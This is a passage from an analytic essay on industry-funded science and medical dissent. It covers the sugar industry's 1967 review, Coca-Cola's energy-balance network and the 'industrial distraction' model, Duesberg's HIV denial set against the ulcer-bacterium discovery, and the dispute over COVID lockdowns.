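The two sides argued again in the letters pages of *Science*, and the exchange narrowed the dispute. In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, the critics Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) denied having concluded that the review meaningfully shaped science or policy. They said they had concluded only that it, together with other evidence, suggested a long history of industry influence. Johns and Oppenheimer replied by quoting interviews in which the critics had told reporters that the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". There is little evidence for that larger claim. Walter Willett, an epidemiologist at the same Harvard school, told The Verge that the low-fat campaign of the 1980s and 1990s came mostly from well-intentioned people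 who had not paid attention to the data.

The narrower claims hold up better. Nobody disputes that the foundation paid for the review, helped to plan it and went unmentioned. The critics also argue that the three scientists judged studies that implicated sugar more harshly than studies that implicated fat. Readers can check this against the review, and if it is true, the review was biased whoever paid for it. Johns and Oppenheimer partly concede the point when they write that reviews in the 1960s usually mixed published findings with the authors' opinions. But the critics have not shown that the money caused the bias, which would require some evidence that Hegsted and his colleagues would have written a different review without it.

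The scientists believed their conclusion beforehand, which is a good defence of them but a much weaker one of the foundation, because a sponsor who wants a particular answer can look for somebody who already believes it. Philosophers call this industrial selection, and the US energy secretary chose authors for the 2025 climate report in the same way.

Kearns and colleagues also allege that in the 1970s the foundation stopped funding a project whose preliminary data suggested that sugar might harm the heart by raising triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and that it neither disclosed the data nor followed them up. This resembles what the cigarette companies did more than the review does, although sponsors drop projects for many reasons and preliminary data are often wrong. Johns and Oppenheimer's published response to the letter does not discuss the dropped project.

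The 1967 review is therefore a poor example of manufactured doubt. The foundation's motive was plainly commercial, but the link between sugar and heart disease was not well supported at the time. De Melo-Martín lists the case among those in which an industry helped to produce a consensus rather than dissent, which describes the foundation's aim better. But if Johns and Oppenheimer are right about the timing, most of that consensus existed before the foundation spent anything on it.

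### Coca-Cola and energy balance

By the time Coca-Cola began promoting research on exercise, the evidence against its product was much stronger. Many studies had linked sugary drinks to weight gain, diabetes and heart disease, and governments were considering taxes on them. The company could no longer deny the link convincingly, so it promoted the idea of "energy balance", which is that people gain weight when they take in more calories than they use. The physics is hard to dispute. Skipping a can of Coke, which contains about 140 calories, has about the same effect on that balance as roughly half an hour of brisk walking.

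In 2014 a group of academics founded the Global Energy Balance Network to spread this idea, with $1.5 million from Coca-Cola. James Hill of the University of Colorado was its president. The network said on its website that the money was an unrestricted gift and that the company had "no input" into the network's activities. Emails that the Associated Press obtained contradict this. Choi (2015), in *Emails reveal Coke's role in anti-obesity group*, reports that the company helped choose the network's leaders, edited its mission statement and suggested material for its website. Hill told one executive that he wanted to help Coca-Cola "avoid the image of being a problem in peoples' lives". He also proposed a large study that could give a company selling "sugar water" a strong reason to promote physical activity.

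The company's own plan for the network is more revealing. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola’s ‘war’ with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) published extracts from a proposal that Rhona Applebaum, Coca-Cola's chief health and science officer, emailed to a few academics in July 2014. The proposal describes a "growing war between the public health community and private industry", in which the science of energy balance could serve as a weapon. The network was to act as an "honest broker" and run a multi-year advocacy campaign. It was to "change the conversation" by offering other solutions rather than attack the company's critics directly. The incriminating words are Coca-Cola's own, although one co-author of the paper works for US Right to Know, the campaign group that obtained the proposal.

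Some of the evidence is more favourable to the company. Applebaum told Hill that openness about working with industry was "non-negotiable". Hill maintained that Coca-Cola had advised only on how to organise the network and that everyone understood the company would be "hands off" afterwards. People who sincerely think Americans exercise too little could also want such a network, whoever paid for it. The emails show that Coca-Cola hoped to profit from the research on exercise, but the research could still be right.

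The proposal called energy balance the only framework that made sense for obesity, but Public Citizen's *Coca-Cola Funds Scientists Who Shift Blame for Obesity Away From Bad Diets* notes that many scientists think exercise has a small effect on weight and diet a larger one. In an introductory video, the network's vice-president, Steven Blair, claimed there was "virtually no compelling evidence" that fast food and sugary drinks were to blame. Fortune (2015) reported that he later took the video down and retreated from the claim. Blair's claim was ordinary denial of a well-supported finding, and no study of exercise could have justified it.

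The University of Colorado returned $1 million in November 2015, while the University of South Carolina kept $500,000 and said nobody had misused it. Coca-Cola's chief executive admitted that the company had not been transparent enough. The network closed on 30 November, citing "resource limitations" (Kmietowicz, 2015, *Coca-Cola funded group set up to promote “energy balance” is disbanded*). Its budget had been a small part of Coca-Cola's spending. Food Politics' *University of Colorado returns Coca-Cola funding for Global Energy Balance Network* reports that the company had spent almost $120 million since 2010 on partnerships with medical and community organisations.

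### Why a rational reader is moved

O'Connor and Freeborn argue that the campaign could have misled people even if Blair had never made the video and every study the company promoted was accurate. They named this technique industrial distraction, and they use a simple model of cause and effect to explain why it works even on readers who reason perfectly.

Imagine a reader who is considering two possible causes of obesity in a population, sugary drinks and inactivity. She thinks each is 50 per cent likely to be at work, and that learning about one by itself would tell her nothing about the other. She also thinks obesity has a 10 per cent chance of rising if neither cause is at work, 80 per cent if one is, and 90 per cent if both are. Out of 1,000 equally likely situations, she would expect this:

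| Causes at work | Situations | Situations in which obesity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 250 | 25 |
| Sugary drinks only | 250 | 200 |
| Inactivity only | 250 | 200 |
| Both | 250 | 225 |

Now she learns that obesity has risen. That leaves 650 situations. Sugary drinks are at work in 425 of them, so her belief that they are a cause rises from 50 to about 65 per cent. Next she reads a sound study, funded by a drinks company, which convinces her that inactivity is at work. Only the last two rows remain, with a total of 425 situations. Sugary drinks are at work in 225 of those, so her belief falls to about 53 per cent.

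She has reasoned correctly from true information. She had become more suspicious of sugary drinks because something had to explain the rise in obesity. The study gave her another explanation, which ruled out the 200 situations in which sugary drinks were the only cause. Statisticians call this "explaining away". In the same way, a doctor may suspect a cold because a patient is sneezing, then think it less likely on learning that the pollen count is high.

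The shift depends on how the two causes combine. In the table, inactivity makes a rise in obesity eight times as likely when people drink little soda (80 per cent instead of 10), but barely more likely when they drink a lot (90 instead of 80). Suppose instead that the chances were 10 per cent with neither cause, 30 with one and 90 with both, so that each cause tripled the chance whether or not the other was present. The reader's belief in sugary drinks would then rise to 75 per cent when she learned that obesity had risen, and stay there when she learned about inactivity. O'Connor and Freeborn give the general condition in a footnote. Smoking and asbestos, for example, come close to multiplying each other's effect on lung cancer, so a reader who knew this would have had little reason to suspect cigarettes less after hearing about asbestos.

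Direct evidence also weakens the effect. Suppose the reader then sees a study of sugary drinks whose results are ten times as likely if the drinks cause obesity as if they don't. Her belief that they do rises to 92 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if she had never heard about inactivity. A reader who knows the research on sugary drinks well will hardly be distracted. Once a finding is established, the technique is therefore more useful against legislators and newspaper readers, who may never see the direct evidence, than against experts.

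O'Connor and Freeborn also model a reader who already knows that people drink a lot of soda and exercise little, and wonders how much harm each habit does. If she becomes surer that inactivity causes obesity but still thinks obesity is as likely as before, she has to attribute less of it to soda. In their example, her estimate of the chance that obesity rises when people drink a lot of soda but stay active falls from 80 to 50 per cent. As they acknowledge, this result depends on several of her other beliefs staying fixed. Otherwise, the new evidence would not force any particular change.

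### Can accurate information do harm?

One objection is that the reader is better off. She has learned something true about inactivity, and if she is now less sure about soda, her evidence supports that. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that the company chose which evidence she would see, so she got plenty about exercise and little about soda. They add that companies pick causes the public has neglected, because those will shift the most blame, and that news reports often exaggerate the results.

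The reply about selection is the most persuasive, because the sponsor's choice of topic misleads readers even if journalists report everything correctly. Selection also makes the usual defence, disclosure of funding, less useful. A reader who discounts a sound study because of who funded it will only end up wrong about exercise. She needs the research on soda, which a disclosure statement doesn't provide.

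O'Connor and Freeborn describe two other variants. In one, a company persuades people that something will prevent the harm, so they see no need to use less of the product. The sugar industry promoted work on enzymes to break up dental plaque and a vaccine against tooth decay. According to Scientific American's *That Time Big Tobacco Hired a Sugar Researcher*, the Sugar Research Foundation said in 1950 that its dental research aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". In the model, a reader who sees tooth decay rising is 93 per cent sure that sugar is responsible, but only 75 per cent sure once she believes in the vaccine.

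The paper argues that this variant typically requires false claims, since a remedy that worked would need no propaganda. That seems too strong. Fluoride reduces tooth decay, and a confectioner could truthfully advertise this to prevent a tax on sweets.

In the other variant, a company draws attention to the side effects of a policy it dislikes. Opponents of wind power, some of them funded by oil and gas money, publicise the birds that turbines kill. Suppose that wind power has an 80 per cent chance of a benefit of 1 unit and a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 1 unit. Its expected value is 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. If accurate research raises the chance of harm to 90 per cent, the expected value falls to −0.1, although nobody has questioned the benefit. Counting the harm is proper, but leaving out the birds that fossil fuels kill is misleading, because studies suggest that those deaths are a more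 serious problem.

### What checking the studies can't settle

Industrial distraction can pass the tests that peer reviewers and journalists usually apply to a suspicious study, which are whether its data are real and its methods sound. An exercise study that Coca-Cola paid for may match one that a government paid for word for word, and O'Connor and Freeborn concede that it can be hard to say whether such work is propaganda or normal science. To prove that a sponsor's research served as a distraction, an investigator has to look at everything the sponsor funded and publicised, and at what it left out. Plans like the one Applebaum emailed can then show whether the pattern was deliberate.

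The pattern alone can't show that, because it can arise without a propagandist. Scientists study what interests them, editors choose what will attract readers, and social media algorithms show people more of what they already click on. Any of these can leave the public knowing much about one cause and little about another. Something like this may have happened with fat and sugar. If most nutrition scientists in the 1960s were working on fat because the early results looked promising, Americans would have heard much more about fat than about sugar even if the Sugar Research Foundation had never funded any research.

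O'Connor and Freeborn therefore propose remedies that address the supply of research rather than its accuracy. A public body could collect industry money and decide which scientists receive it, so that a drinks company could not choose to fund only research on exercise. They acknowledge that companies would try to influence the body, and that central funders tend to reward scientists who have already done well, including those who succeeded with the help of industry money. Some philosophers suggest awarding grants by lottery to avoid this.

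The second proposal would require companies to provide context, so that Coca-Cola could publicise research on inactivity only if it also mentioned the link between soda and diabetes. Somebody would have to decide which context to require, which would have been fairly easy for soda in 2014. But if a regulator in 1967 had asked the leading experts what Americans most needed to know about diet and heart disease, they would probably have said saturated fat, and the regulator might have made Yudkin's sponsors print a warning about it.

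## HIV and stomach ulcers: two challenges to medical consensus

Two challenges to medical consensus in the 1980s concerned whether a microbe that doctors kept finding in sick people had caused their illness or merely lived in them. Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, wrongly argued from 1987 that HIV was harmless and did not cause AIDS. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two hospital doctors in Perth, Australia, argued from 1983 that a bacterium causes most peptic ulcers (sores in the stomach or in the duodenum just below it). They were right, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

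Nobody could have worked out whom to believe from the financial interests involved. Duesberg's dissent ran against the interests of drug companies, and Miller notes that critics have used this fact against Biddle and Leuschner's account of harmful dissent. By contrast, two drug companies helped to pay for Marshall's main treatment trial.

### The case against HIV

Duesberg was already a distinguished expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, when he took up AIDS. He and a colleague had discovered cancer-causing genes in viruses in 1970, and the US National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1986, according to an obituary by his friend Hehlmann (2026), *Prof. Peter Duesberg*. In *Retroviruses as carcinogens and pathogens* (1987), which was largely about cancer, he argued that these viruses are common in healthy animals and people and hardly ever do harm. He extended this view to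 AIDS and concluded that HIV "is not sufficient to cause AIDS" (quoted in *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*).

Duesberg gave more reasons the next year in *HIV is Not the Cause of AIDS*, published in *Science*. The virus copies itself within a day or two in the laboratory and provokes antibodies within a month or two, yet AIDS appeared on average eight years after infection, when the virus seemed dormant. Retroviruses do not usually kill the cells they infect. The AIDS test detects antibodies, which he took as a sign that the body had already beaten the virus.

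In a later paper, *AIDS Epidemiology*, he added that 91 per cent of American patients were male and that the disease was not spreading exponentially, as a new infection should. He suggested that HIV was only a marker. In his view, people who injected drugs or had many sexual partners tended to pick up the virus, but something else about their lives, chiefly the drugs, ruined their immune systems. Fisher had argued similarly about smoking, proposing a gene as the confounder.

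Some of this was fair in 1987. Hehlmann, who edited a journal on AIDS, recalls that the steps leading from infection to AIDS were then far from clear. *UK Infected Blood Inquiry*, a history of the contamination of British blood products, describes how the virologist Richard Tedder was still considering in February 1984 whether AIDS in people with haemophilia was caused by an infection or by repeated infusions of foreign protein overwhelming their immune systems. Scientists identified the virus that May. They also learned that the infusions did disturb the immune cells of patients who had no HIV, although this did not account for AIDS.

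Other parts of the case against HIV were weak from the start. An infection that first spread among gay men and people who shared needles would affect mostly men for some years. A long delay between infection and illness is no argument against HIV as the cause either, since lung cancer appears decades after the first cigarette.

### How the evidence answered him

Karetnikov (2015), in *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*, lists the main findings in reply to an article that had revived Duesberg's doubts and that the journal retracted in 2019. Doctors can detect HIV in all AIDS patients, AIDS occurs only in people with HIV, and people with more of the virus are more likely to progress to AIDS. Many children born to mothers with HIV developed AIDS and died, and their sexual behaviour could not have been the cause. The most useful comparison is among people who had never taken drugs against HIV.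 Those with the virus died at a much higher rate than those without it, so the drugs could not have caused the difference.

Duesberg had long blamed AIDS on "poppers", the amyl nitrite that some gay men inhaled. When people who had never used poppers developed AIDS, those who denied the role of HIV extended the list to cocaine, heroin, steroids and antibiotics, according to *HIV Denial in the Internet Era*. They attributed AIDS in Africa to malnutrition and poor sanitation. If each group of patients had a different cause, it would be a remarkable coincidence that all the groups carry the same virus.

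Treatment with antiretroviral drugs, which attack HIV, provided a more direct test of whether the virus causes AIDS. If it did not, suppressing it should do nothing for patients, and if the drugs themselves caused AIDS, as some deniers held, patients who took more of them should have died sooner. A randomised trial tested the first of these drugs, AZT, in 1987. Ten years later, another trial showed that adding a third drug to a combination of two worked much better. In an interview about *Antiretroviral Therapy*, his model of the South African epidemic, the physician Michael April estimated that treatment had saved 2.8 million years of life there since 2004.

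By the late 1990s, then, Duesberg's position had very little left to support it. That was when a president adopted it.

### South Africa under Mbeki

In 1999 Thabo Mbeki was under pressure to provide AZT, which reduces the risk that a pregnant woman will pass HIV to her baby. He said that the drug was toxic and that his government would not supply it. Then he questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, which cast doubt on every drug that targets the virus.

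Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) point out in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* that lack of money can't explain everything the South African government did. Nevirapine can protect a baby from HIV with a single dose to the mother and one to the child. In 2000 its maker offered the drug free for five years, but the government restricted its use. The government also obstructed a $72 million grant from an international fund to the province of KwaZulu-Natal, and its health minister promoted lemon juice, beetroot and garlic.

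For each year, Chigwedere and colleagues multiplied the number of people who died of AIDS by the difference between the share of patients who could feasibly have received treatment and the share who did. For 2004 this gives 320,000 × (40% − 10%), or 96,000.

| Year | AIDS deaths | Patients treated | Patients who could have been treated | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
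| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |
| Total | | | | 334,300 |

A "life lost" here means a death that treatment would have postponed by 6.7 years on average, so the total loss is about 2.2 million years of life. A similar calculation for newborns gives about 35,000 avoidable infections and another 1.6 million years lost. It uses a trial in which nevirapine cut transmission by 47 per cent compared with a very short course of AZT.

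The figures in the column on who could have been treated are a judgement, and the total depends heavily on them. If coverage had reached 40 per cent by 2005, the total would fall to 226,800. At 70 per cent, roughly what neighbouring Namibia achieved, it would rise to 503,300. Chigwedere and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the government's decisions, although a willing government would also have run short of clinics and nurses. They allowed for this by assuming much lower coverage than the 85 per cent Botswana reached, but Botswana and Namibia have far smaller populations and may have been easier to supply.

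A second estimate, by the South African economist Nicoli Nattrass, makes its comparison within South Africa instead of between countries. It uses the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy and gave out the drugs. Nattrass calculated that if the rest of the country had matched the province, it could have prevented about 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007. The campaign site AIDSTruth, in *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*, treats the two totals as confirming each other. They agree less closely than that, because Nattrass covered nine years and Chigwedere and colleagues covered six, so the yearly averages are about 38,000 and 56,000 deaths. Neither estimate separates deaths that followed from doubting HIV from deaths that followed from exaggerating the dangers of the drugs, so nobody can say how many to trace to Duesberg's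 argument in particular.

### A bacterium in the stomach

Warren, a pathologist, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample in 1979, and Marshall, then a trainee, joined him in 1981. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997), by the philosopher Paul Thagard, describes what they did next. In 1982 they examined samples from 100 patients who had come for a stomach inspection. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. The laboratory had been throwing out its culture plates after two days, and colonies appeared only when staff happened to leave one in the incubator over the Easter holiday.

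When Marshall and Warren published the study in *The Lancet* in 1984, they wrote that it could not prove cause and effect, but that they believed the bacterium was probably involved in ulcers. Their caution was justified, because bacteria might settle in tissue that something else has already damaged. Duesberg soon made much the same argument about HIV.

The response to Marshall was mixed. Some people laughed, and the Australian Gastroenterological Society accepted 59 of 67 submissions for its 1983 meeting, but not his. Microbiologists at a workshop in Brussels that year, however, took a strong interest, and several soon found the bacterium in their own patients. The popular version omits this early interest and has the medical world laughing until Marshall drank the bacteria and proved his point. *Publish or perish*, an essay on how science treats unexpected discoveries, similarly claims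 that "Nobody believed them".

Stomach specialists had better reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers than popular accounts suggest. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* points out that acid-reducing drugs healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo. Although the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs, which hinted that the acid theory was incomplete, few medical theories had such a high success rate. Most people who carry *H. pylori* also never get an ulcer.

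Doctors had also encountered the bacterial theory before. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, describe early twentieth-century researchers who thought bacteria caused ulcers, but whose results others could not reproduce. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought the bacteria lived in the teeth and tonsils and recommended removing the infected parts. After analysing the medical literature of the decade before 1954, Radomski and colleagues also concluded that researchers had largely abandoned the theory before the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published his study that year. Their finding corrects a story that philosophers of science had repeated for years, in which Palmer's study alone ended the theory. Palmer had looked for bacteria in 1,180 people and found none, but he used a stain that could not show them.

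Marshall's famous experiment on himself was good evidence that the bacterium can cause gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but it proved less about ulcers than its reputation suggests. In 1984 he swallowed a culture of the bacteria, and about a week later he was vomiting and had foul breath. Samples showed gastritis, but he never developed an ulcer. The evidence that the bacterium causes ulcers was still "meager" in the mid-1980s, as Thagard puts it in *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997). Conference talks that promoted the idea before anyone had done the trials annoyed even specialists who liked it.

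### The treatment trials

Marshall, Warren and their colleagues began the first large trial in 1985. They randomly gave 100 patients with a duodenal ulcer and the bacterium either an acid-reducing drug or bismuth, a metal compound that kills the bacterium. Each patient also received either an antibiotic or a placebo. Ulcers healed in 92 per cent of the patients who had lost the bacterium after ten weeks and in 61 per cent of those who still had it. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84 per cent of the patients who still had the bacterium and in 21 per cent of the others.

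Critics rightly objected that bismuth might heal ulcers by acting on the stomach's mucous layer, regardless of its effect on bacteria, and that patients could guess which treatment they were getting because bismuth blackens the stools. Austrian researchers therefore left bismuth out of their 1993 trial. Thagard reports that ulcers came back in 85 per cent of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and in 2 per cent of those who also took antibiotics. A Dutch trial showed that the old acid theory had been partly right. Bismuth and antibiotics cured 83 per cent of patients, and adding an acid-reducing drug raised this to 98 per cent.

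In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health convened a panel whose members had no stake in the dispute. It heard from 22 speakers, some of them sceptics, and recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the bacterium. This was eleven years after Warren and Marshall's first published letters and six after their trial. By comparison, fourteen years passed between Doll and Hill's first study of smoking and the Surgeon General's report. Tanenbaum (2005), in *Delayed Gratification*, writes that "decades passed" before most doctors prescribed antibiotics. Practice did lag behind research, and in 1996 many doctors still treated ulcers with acid-reducing drugs alone. Industry did not cause this lag. Thagard found that the makers of Zantac and Tagamet, two of the most lucrative drugs ever sold, did not resist the bacterial theory, although they had a strong financial motive to do so.

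### What an observer could have seen

In 1987, anyone judging the two dissenters by reputation would have favoured Duesberg, who was wrong about HIV, over Marshall, who was right about ulcers. Duesberg belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, while Marshall had started training in gastroenterology only six years earlier. Both men were mocked. Weiss and Jaffe (1990), in *Duesberg, HIV and AIDS*, likened doubts that AIDS was infectious to the old belief that epidemics came from evil vapours, and many gastroenterologists thought Marshall was crazy. Both men were also stubborn and surer than their evidence allowed.

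Koch's postulates, the traditional test of whether a microbe causes a disease, date from the 1880s. They require that the microbe be present in every case of the disease, grow in the laboratory and produce the disease in a new host. HIV had met all three by the mid-1990s. *H. pylori* had not met the third for ulcers, and in 1995 John Graham argued in *The Lancet* that medical bodies should therefore stop recommending its eradication. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder* (2026) makes a similar objection. Insisting on the postulates would have led to the right conclusion about AIDS but the wrong one about ulcers, which supports Hill's refusal to turn his viewpoints into rules.

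Independent replication separated the two cases early. By the mid-1980s, laboratories in several countries had found Marshall and Warren's bacterium. Some researchers who set out to refute its link with disease confirmed it instead. One cancer researcher, who had called Marshall's claim a "totally crazy hypothesis" and thought it worth disproving, came to accept that the bacterium was a major factor in stomach cancer as well as ulcers. Duesberg never did experiments on AIDS, so other laboratories had no new result of his to check. The evidence for his alternative explanation included correlations between AIDS and toxic substances, but Skeptic's *The AIDS Heresies* (1995) notes that epidemiologists had shown these to be artificial a decade earlier.

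Both sides made testable predictions. Marshall and Warren's theory implied that ulcers would not return if doctors eliminated the bacterium, and by 1988 they had tried this. Duesberg's theory implied that people who avoided the drugs he blamed would not get AIDS. Such people did get AIDS, and the list of drugs grew. The two sides also responded differently to criticism, although this took longer to see. When critics attributed the ulcer cures to bismuth, researchers ran a trial without it, in which the theory could have failed. According to Hehlmann, Duesberg remained unsatisfied because the case for HIV rested on epidemiology, which he disliked as a chemist. Further surveys of patients were therefore unlikely to change his mind.

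The harm each dissent could do if it was wrong was clear from the beginning. An ulcer patient who took antibiotics unnecessarily risked side effects and could go back to the old drugs. A person with AIDS who went without treatment would probably die. If an official in 2000 thought Duesberg was as likely to be right as wrong, treatment had an even chance of adding 6.7 years to a patient's life, by Chigwedere and colleagues' figure. If Duesberg was right, the drugs would have had to shorten each life by more than 6.7 years for withholding them to be the better choice, and few people with advanced AIDS had that long left. Even an official who was 90 per cent sure of Duesberg should have withheld the drugs only if they shortened each life by more than about nine months. Deniers claimed that the drugs were deadly, but the trials had already measured their side effects, and the claim was especially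 far-fetched for a single dose of nevirapine. To justify withholding treatment, Mbeki needed to be almost certain that Duesberg was right, when nearly every expert disagreed.

Some dissenters are right even though observers have no way to know it at the time. John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, decided in 1958 that an infection caused ulcers and began treating them with a mixture of antibiotics. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. But he never saw or grew the bacterium, and his evidence was mostly that his patients were grateful, which can also be true of a quack's patients. A medical journal rejected his paper and a disciplinary committee fined him. Science-Based Medicine concludes that only hindsight makes him look like an innovator rather than a crank. In 1967 he asked the health minister to have a state hospital treat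 50 patients with his pills and 50 in the usual way. The authorities refused, and he died in 1980, the year after Warren first noticed the bacteria in Perth.

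## COVID-19: accusations made before the evidence had settled

COVID-19 was less than two years old when a medical journal published the accusation that critics of lockdowns were the new merchants of doubt.

### The charge in the *BMJ*

Gorski and Yamey (2021), in *Covid-19 and the new merchants of doubt*, mainly criticised three scientists, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford. On 4 October 2020 the three had signed the *Great Barrington Declaration* (2020), an open letter against lockdowns. They wrote that the old and infirm were more than a thousand times as likely to die of COVID-19 as the young, and that lockdowns were causing people to miss cancer screenings and childhood vaccinations. They proposed "focused protection", in which people at low risk would return to normal life and build up immunity by catching the virus, while society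 shielded everyone else. For example, nursing homes would be staffed with people who had already had the virus.

Much of Gorski and Yamey's evidence was about money and connections. The declaration came out of a meeting at the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a libertarian think tank that had received funds from the Charles Koch Foundation. An AIER subsidiary ran a $284 million fund with holdings in oil companies and Philip Morris International. Gupta had received almost £90,000 from a foundation named after Georg von Opel, a wealthy donor to Britain's Conservative Party. The three also met President Trump's health secretary in October 2020 and joined Florida's governor for a video discussion the following March. Gorski and Yamey concluded that doctors were facing a "well-funded sophisticated science denialist campaign" rather than an orthodox scientific debate.

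Ten days after publication, the *BMJ* corrected four statements in the article. The first correction changed the claim that billionaires had "funded" proponents of herd immunity to say that they had "provided support". The second stated that AIER had hosted the conference and promoted the declaration, but had not sponsored it. The third stated that AIER had received money from Koch's foundation, and no longer placed it in a network that Koch funded. The fourth described Scott Atlas, a Trump adviser, as a contributor to AIER. Each change weakened the stated link between the scientists and the money, but the article's conclusion did not change.

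In a letter to the journal, reposted as *AIER responds to anti-GBD screed in BMJ* (2021), the institute complained that Gorski and Yamey had misrepresented it. It has also played down its part in the declaration, although its own announcement presents the declaration as the result of its meeting. Kulldorff replied in The Spectator Australia that lockdown had moved "from untested theory to unchallengeable orthodoxy". In *The Retreat of Scientific Debate*, the geographer Mike Hulme, who co-signed the declaration, objected to the comparison with climate denial and accused Gorski and Yamey of trying to close down discussion.

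The corrected evidence still shows that a political organisation promoted the declaration and that the declaration's authors influenced governments, but not that anybody paid them to hold their views. The article is also vague about which established finding they were attacking. Gorski and Yamey wrote that their opponents denied that "evidence-based public health measures" work, but that phrase covers masks, contact tracing, distancing, lockdowns and vaccines, and the evidence for some was far better than for others.

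### Russell and Patterson's objections

Accusations of manufacturing doubt were common. Russell and Patterson (2023), in *Post-Truth and the Rhetoric of “Following the Science”*, found on Google Scholar that almost 800 of about 6,000 works citing *Merchants of Doubt* discussed COVID-19. Some may cite the book only in passing, or to disagree with it, but Russell and Patterson think many writers assumed its lessons applied to a new disease.

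They object that the dissenters' views differed too widely for any industry to have gained from them consistently. Lockdowns hurt airlines and restaurants but helped online shops. They add that Gupta had published her arguments before she received the von Opel money, so the donor probably chose her because he liked her opinions. As with Hegsted and the sugar industry, this is a better defence of the scientist than of the donor.

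The objection about industry is weaker against *Merchants of Doubt* itself, because Oreskes and Conway argued that the physicists of the Marshall Institute acted mainly out of political conviction. A libertarian think tank that opposes lockdowns on principle fits that pattern well, even if no company profits.

Russell and Patterson's second, more damaging objection is that nobody could have found the kind of agreement about lockdowns in 2020 that Oreskes had found about the cause of climate change, because the disease was new and experts were publicly divided. Eleven days after the declaration, *The Lancet* published a rival statement, the John Snow Memorandum, under the title "Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic". Its signatories called the plan to rely on natural immunity "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". Yamey disclosed that he had helped write the memorandum,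 so he had already taken a side in the dispute he was judging.

In a 2021 preface to her book *Why Trust Science?*, Oreskes called the three people who wrote the declaration "anti-experts". She had argued in the book that science earns trust through a community of trained people who check one another's work. Russell and Patterson answer that the three were tenured, widely published and working in their own fields, so by Oreskes's own test they belonged to that community. Her test can be used to decide who is qualified to take part in a scientific argument, but not to exclude a qualified person for reaching an unpopular conclusion.

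Some qualified experts dissented, but that doesn't prove that experts were evenly split. Russell and Patterson cite about 16,000 scientists' signatures on the declaration, but people who signed online chose for themselves whether to register as scientists, doctors or concerned citizens. Gorski, writing for Science-Based Medicine, compared the list with older petitions that made a small minority look large. PolitiFact reported that thousands of doctors had denounced the declaration. Neither side's signatures measured expert opinion, because people who sign petitions aren't a representative sample of experts.

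Their third objection is that officials and scientists presented value judgements as science. Suppose everyone agrees that closing a city's schools for a month would prevent ten deaths and make 50,000 children miss a month of lessons. People who accept both figures can still disagree about closing the schools, and no epidemiologist can tell them who is right. During the pandemic, "follow the science" often concealed this kind of choice. The Great Barrington Declaration, which opposed lockdowns, also presented a value judgement as science. It introduced its signatories as epidemiologists and public health scientists, then made the moral judgement that keeping students out of school was "a grave injustice".

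Russell and Patterson sometimes overstate their case themselves. They write that governments abandoned many of the measures Oreskes had praised because the measures were ineffective. But governments also dropped restrictions because vaccines had made infection less dangerous, and restrictions dropped for that reason may have worked earlier. New Zealand, one of Oreskes's examples, kept deaths very low until most of its adults had been vaccinated.

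### What some dissenters got wrong

In May 2020 Gupta told the website UnHerd that the epidemic was on its way out in Britain. She thought the virus killed fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people it infected, and probably closer to 1 in 10,000. The country had by then recorded about 36,000 deaths, which would imply more than 36 million infections at the first rate and about 360 million at the second.

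| Deaths per infection | Infections needed for 36,000 deaths | Share of the UK population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 360 million | More than 500% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36 million | 54% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.6 million | 5% |

Gupta's preferred figure was impossible, and her upper limit could be right only if more than half the country had already caught the virus. Antibody surveys in England that month suggested that about 7 per cent had. Gupta argued that antibody tests missed people who had fought off the virus in other ways. This was possible, but it would have had to be true of tens of millions of people. More than 80,000 people in Britain died of COVID-19 between September 2020 and March 2021.

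Critics have treated other dissenters' numbers less fairly. In March 2020 the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis calculated that about 10,000 Americans would die if 1 per cent of the population caught the virus and 0.3 per cent of those people died. He was illustrating how little anybody knew, and his figure was far below the eventual toll of more than a million mainly because he supposed that only 1 per cent would be infected. Russell and Patterson are right that critics misrepresented his article, in which he mostly asked for better data.

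Bad advice could lead to deaths. Gorski and Yamey cite a *Sunday Times* report that Gupta and two other scientists advised Boris Johnson against a short national lockdown in September 2020, and that he delayed. The microbiologist Alan McNally attributed an estimated 1.3 million extra infections to the delay. If between 0.5 and 1 per cent of those people died, the delay led to 6,500 to 13,000 deaths. Gupta and her Oxford colleague Carl Heneghan dispute the account of what they told Johnson, and he made the decision himself.

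Focused protection was meant to bring herd immunity within about three months. Britain began vaccinating people on 8 December 2020, nine weeks after the declaration, so many of those who avoided the virus that autumn could have some protection from a vaccine when they were exposed later. Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya couldn't have known the vaccine trials would succeed so soon. But several large trials were already under way, and giving so little weight to the chance that one would work was a serious weakness of the plan.

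### Where the virus came from

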